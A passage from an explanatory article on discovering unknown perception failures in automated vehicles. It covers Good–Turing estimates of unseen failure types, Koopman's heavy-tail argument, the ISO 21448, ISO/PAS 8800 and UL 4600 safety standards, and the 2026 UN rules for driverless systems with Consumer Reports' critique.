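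Testing many groups also produces false discoveries. If engineers test 1,000 harmless attributes at a significance level of 1 per cent, about ten will seem to matter by chance. They can confirm a finding by collecting new images of people with umbrellas and checking whether the miss rate is still high. Photographing the same people with and without an umbrella would be even better, because it would separate the effect of the umbrella from that of the rain that usually comes with it.

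*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) deals with errors that no known condition explains. Its method represents the triggering conditions that experts have identified in a Bayesian network, then uses a statistical test to check whether the remaining errors could be random. At a significance level of 5 per cent, about 50 of 1,000 harmless scene patterns would fail the test by chance. If 120 fail, the method attributes the excess to a new triggering condition and adds it to the network as an unidentified condition. In Madala and Do's terms, this turns an unknown unknown into a known unknown. Engineers can then examine the 120 patterns to identify the condition.

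### Surprises from the fleet

All these methods depend on labelled data or a simulator. Cars in service encounter things that are in neither, and a large fleet encounters them much sooner than a small one. A test fleet covering a million kilometres a year would encounter a failure type that occurs once in 10 million kilometres about once every ten years. Waymo's fleet would encounter it about every three weeks at the weekly distance it was covering in October 2025.

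Cars record more data than engineers can review, so software has to select the important moments. It can save a recording when the car brakes hard, when two sensor channels disagree, when a track ends in the middle of the road, or when a road user moves in a way the software did not predict. In Tempe, the repeated reclassification of the pedestrian would have been a suitable trigger several seconds before the crash.

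Engineers can also use later frames to check earlier ones. If the detector reports nothing and a second later clearly detects a person 10 metres away, that person was almost certainly already nearby when it reported nothing. This produces labels for missed objects without a human annotator, but it doesn't work for people the car never detects.

Waymo's recalls are among the best public records of failures found by operating a fleet. Together with the NTSB's Austin report, they cover six failures: the towed pickup, the flood, the ramp closures, the construction zones entered between cones, and two causes of passing a school bus. Real events confirmed each failure, which is the strongest kind of confirmation but also the most dangerous to obtain.

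### Estimating what has not appeared

A list of discovered failures can also provide an estimate of what is missing from it. Suppose engineers have recorded 200 failure events and sorted them by type, and 12 events are the only one of their type. The Good–Turing rule, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates the probability that the next event will be of a type not yet seen as

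N₁ / n = 12 / 200 = 6 per cent

where N₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and n is the total number of events.

If we remove one of the 200 events at random, the probability that its type is missing from the other 199 is 12/200, because this happens only when the removed event is one of the 12 singles. The next event on the road relates to the 200 recorded events in nearly the same way as the removed event relates to the other 199, so the probability that its type is new is also about 12/200.

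The estimate is imprecise with so few events. If nine other types occurred exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 11 per cent. The estimate also covers only the missing types' share of events, not how many types are missing. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a lower bound on that number of about N₁² / 2N₂, where N₂ is the number of types seen twice. Here the bound is 144/18 = 8 types, but there could be thousands if each is rare enough.

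*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the rule to situations that a model has encountered too seldom to be reliable in them. It sets a minimum number of observations, τ, and estimates the total probability of all situations with fewer than that. One way to calculate this from the counts is to add up the events whose type occurred at most τ times and divide by n. If five types in the example occurred three times each, and the engineers require at least three observations, the result is

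(12 × 1 + 9 × 2 + 5 × 3) / 200 = 22.5 per cent

So although only 6 per cent of future events would be entirely new, more than a fifth would be of types for which the engineers have at most two examples. The paper proposes using such figures to decide when a model should abstain from answering.

Engineers can also use the rule to estimate how much they would gain by fixing the failure types they have found. Suppose the 200 events occurred over 10 million kilometres, or 20 per million. If the engineers eliminate every type on the list and introduce no new failures, about 1.2 events per million kilometres will remain, all of types they have never seen.

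### When the estimate breaks down

The Good–Turing rule is valid only if future events come from the same source as past ones, which may not be true after a software update. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) warns that every update, perhaps weekly, could invalidate previous experience, as could continual changes in the environment. Waymo's August 2025 release introduced a new way of passing school buses, so no count of earlier failures could have included it. Starting a new count with each release avoids this problem but leaves very few events to count.

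Moving to a new city has a similar effect. Even if the list of failure modes from Phoenix is nearly complete, engineers can learn little from it about how the car will handle snow, trams or unfamiliar road signs. They can make a separate estimate for each city, but they have no events to count in a city where the fleet has just arrived.

The estimate also depends on how finely engineers divide events into types. If they put the 12 single events into a broad category called "missed pedestrian", which already has 40 entries, N₁ and the estimate both fall to zero, even though the car hasn't changed. If they treat every event as unique, the estimate is 100 per cent. A sensible rule is to put two events in the same type only if one repair would prevent both, although engineers may not know whether it would until they have made the repair.

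The estimate also depends on how failures that occur together are counted. In Waymo's record, counting every vehicle separately, and treating the 12 school bus citations as 12 events, gives 29 events of the six types. Two types, the flood and the remote assistant's error, occurred once, so the estimate is 2/29, or 7 per cent. But two of the cars hit the same towed pickup, and seven cars entered construction zones on one day. If failures of the same type on the same day count as one event, there are 18 events and four types that occurred once, so the estimate rises to 4/18, or 22 per cent. Neither figure is a sound estimate for Waymo's fleet, because the events come from different software versions and only include failures that became public. The second way of counting is still better, because events with a shared cause are not independent observations.

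Finally, like the crash reports, the count leaves out failures that nobody noticed.

### Many rare failures

Finding and repairing failures works well if a few types cause most of the risk. Philip Koopman, who studies automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, warned in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that automated vehicles may instead face a "heavy tail" of surprises, meaning a very large number of rare types that together occur often. This could make a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing ineffective.

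The table compares two invented cars with the same overall failure rate.

| | Few common types | Many rare types |
|---|---|---|
| Number of types | 10 | 100,000 |
| Frequency of each type | Once in 1 million km | Once in 10 billion km |
| All failures together | 10 per million km | 10 per million km |
| Types found in a test of 10 million km | All 10 | About 100 |
| Failure rate after repairing those types | Close to 0 | 9.99 per million km |

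For the second car, even a test of a billion kilometres followed by perfect repairs would remove less than 10 per cent of the failures. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), Koopman and Michael Wagner concluded that if the tail is heavy, a company may be unable to afford to find enough unknown hazardous scenarios to be highly confident in its car, even when all the evidence on known hazards suggests the car is safe enough.

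A heavy tail also undermines the practice of judging hazards one at a time. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, the car industry tends to identify hazards and reduce each one until it no longer poses an unreasonable risk by itself. Each type in the right-hand column might pass this test because it occurs only once in 10 billion kilometres, but together they cause a failure every 100,000 kilometres.

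Good–Turing estimates can help show whether real failures follow this pattern. The share of failures that are of a new type falls to almost zero within a few million kilometres for the first car, but stays close to 100 per cent for the second. A company that published this share for successive periods would provide useful evidence about its own tail of rare failures.

The strength of the argument also depends on how many types one repair removes. The table assumes one, but a general safeguard, such as the lidar check in Perception Simplex, may remove thousands at once. Koopman agreed in 2018 that generalising from observed data to classes of unusual situations would help. This is a good reason to prefer general safeguards, despite their own gaps, to a growing list of special cases.

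More recently, Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* called remote assistance the "unlikely hero" for unusual situations and urged the industry to take its effectiveness more seriously. A remote person can make sense of a scene that no engineer anticipated, but the car first has to recognise that it needs help. The Austin school bus incident showed that the person can also be wrong.

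### What the standards require

Safety standards call for a convincing argument that the remaining risk is small, because they cannot require a list of unknown failures. The criterion in ISO 21448 is that the probability of encountering an unknown scenario that leads to hazardous behaviour is "sufficiently small". According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard does not define this numerically but suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk.

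According to Burton, the standard requires the company to set a quantitative acceptance criterion for each safety goal, such as a maximum rate of hazardous behaviour. The company must also set validation targets, which are test results that would support the claim that the car meets the criterion. Burton doubts that a measured failure rate is enough, because a simple test counts every input equally, whereas the real rate depends on how often each input occurs. If a detector fails on 1 per cent of daytime images and 10 per cent of night images, a test set with equal numbers of both gives a failure rate of 5.5 per cent. In a car that drives by day 90 per cent of the time, the rate would be 1.9 per cent. Engineers can correct for day and night, but not for conditions whose frequency they don't know. Burton therefore wants evidence about the causes of a model's errors as well as direct measurements.

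ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to artificial intelligence in road vehicles and builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It calls for an assurance argument that covers the training and test data, the model's insufficiencies and monitoring after release. It does not set a universal failure rate.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped draft, is built around the *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The standard also requires the company to define safety performance indicators, measurements that can show when a claim in the safety case is false. For example, if the safety case claims that the detector loses a nearby pedestrian at most once in 100,000 kilometres, the company has to measure how often this happens in its fleet. An unknown failure mode may then push an indicator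 past its limit before anyone understands the cause.

In April 2024, researchers and engineers discussed these standards at a seminar in Dagstuhl, Germany. Their report, *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues), agrees that unknown unknowns are unavoidable for autonomous systems in the real world. It calls ISO 21448 "notoriously ambiguous" on machine learning and notes that the standard gives no guidance on how safe is safe enough.

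The participants also criticised companies they had observed that drive a certain distance with a safety driver and without a crash, remove the driver, and extrapolate from the growing total. A single crash substantially changes the estimate, and the company may then argue that the crash was too rare to count or that the next software version has fixed the problem. The seminar discussed taking the starting estimate from a strong safety case and updating it with fleet data. Engineers could update individual claims, such as the failure rate of one component, as well as the overall crash rate. This makes better use of the data, but the starting estimate still depends on how well the safety case accounts for what its authors do not know.

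### The UN rules and their critics

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules consist of two parallel texts, a UN Regulation for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale and a Global Technical Regulation that also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

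According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the technical regulation requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, carry out tests in simulation and on both tracks and real roads, make a safety case for the whole driving task, and monitor and report after release. The monitoring most directly concerns unknown failures. The draft required manufacturers to report critical occurrences promptly and broader trends periodically.

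Commenting on that draft in February, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) supported the safety case and the reporting but found the evidence requirements incomplete. The draft's standard was safety equivalent to that of a "competent and careful human driver", which Consumer Reports considered insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it. The organisation also warned that if American regulators adopted the approach without independent assessment, the safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which only the manufacturer decides whether its car is safe enough.

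The second objection applies mainly to the United States. Under the draft, regulators would review the safety management system, evaluate the safety case and might run their own tests. An approval authority can do this before a car goes on sale, but NHTSA usually acts only once vehicles are on the road. Independent reviewers would not know about the undiscovered failures either, but they could question whether the manufacturer divided its failures into sensible types, or whether its test data came from the current software.

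The first objection is harder to resolve, because nobody has a reliable method for proving in advance that unknown failures are rare enough. A detailed numerical limit might encourage manufacturers to choose the assumptions that meet it. More guidance on evidence is coming. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft that its drafters expected to restructure and refine for a meeting in mid-September, nearly three months after the vote. The international motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but described them as the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

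Consumer Reports also asked for more informative reports after release. It wanted them to state whether the car was outside its operational design domain, whether a system failed, whether the car tried to reach a minimal-risk condition, and whether a remote assistant was involved. It also asked for the distance driven, which would let regulators calculate failure rates and compare them over time. To apply the Good–Turing rule, regulators would also need the type of each failure and the software version, neither of which it requested.
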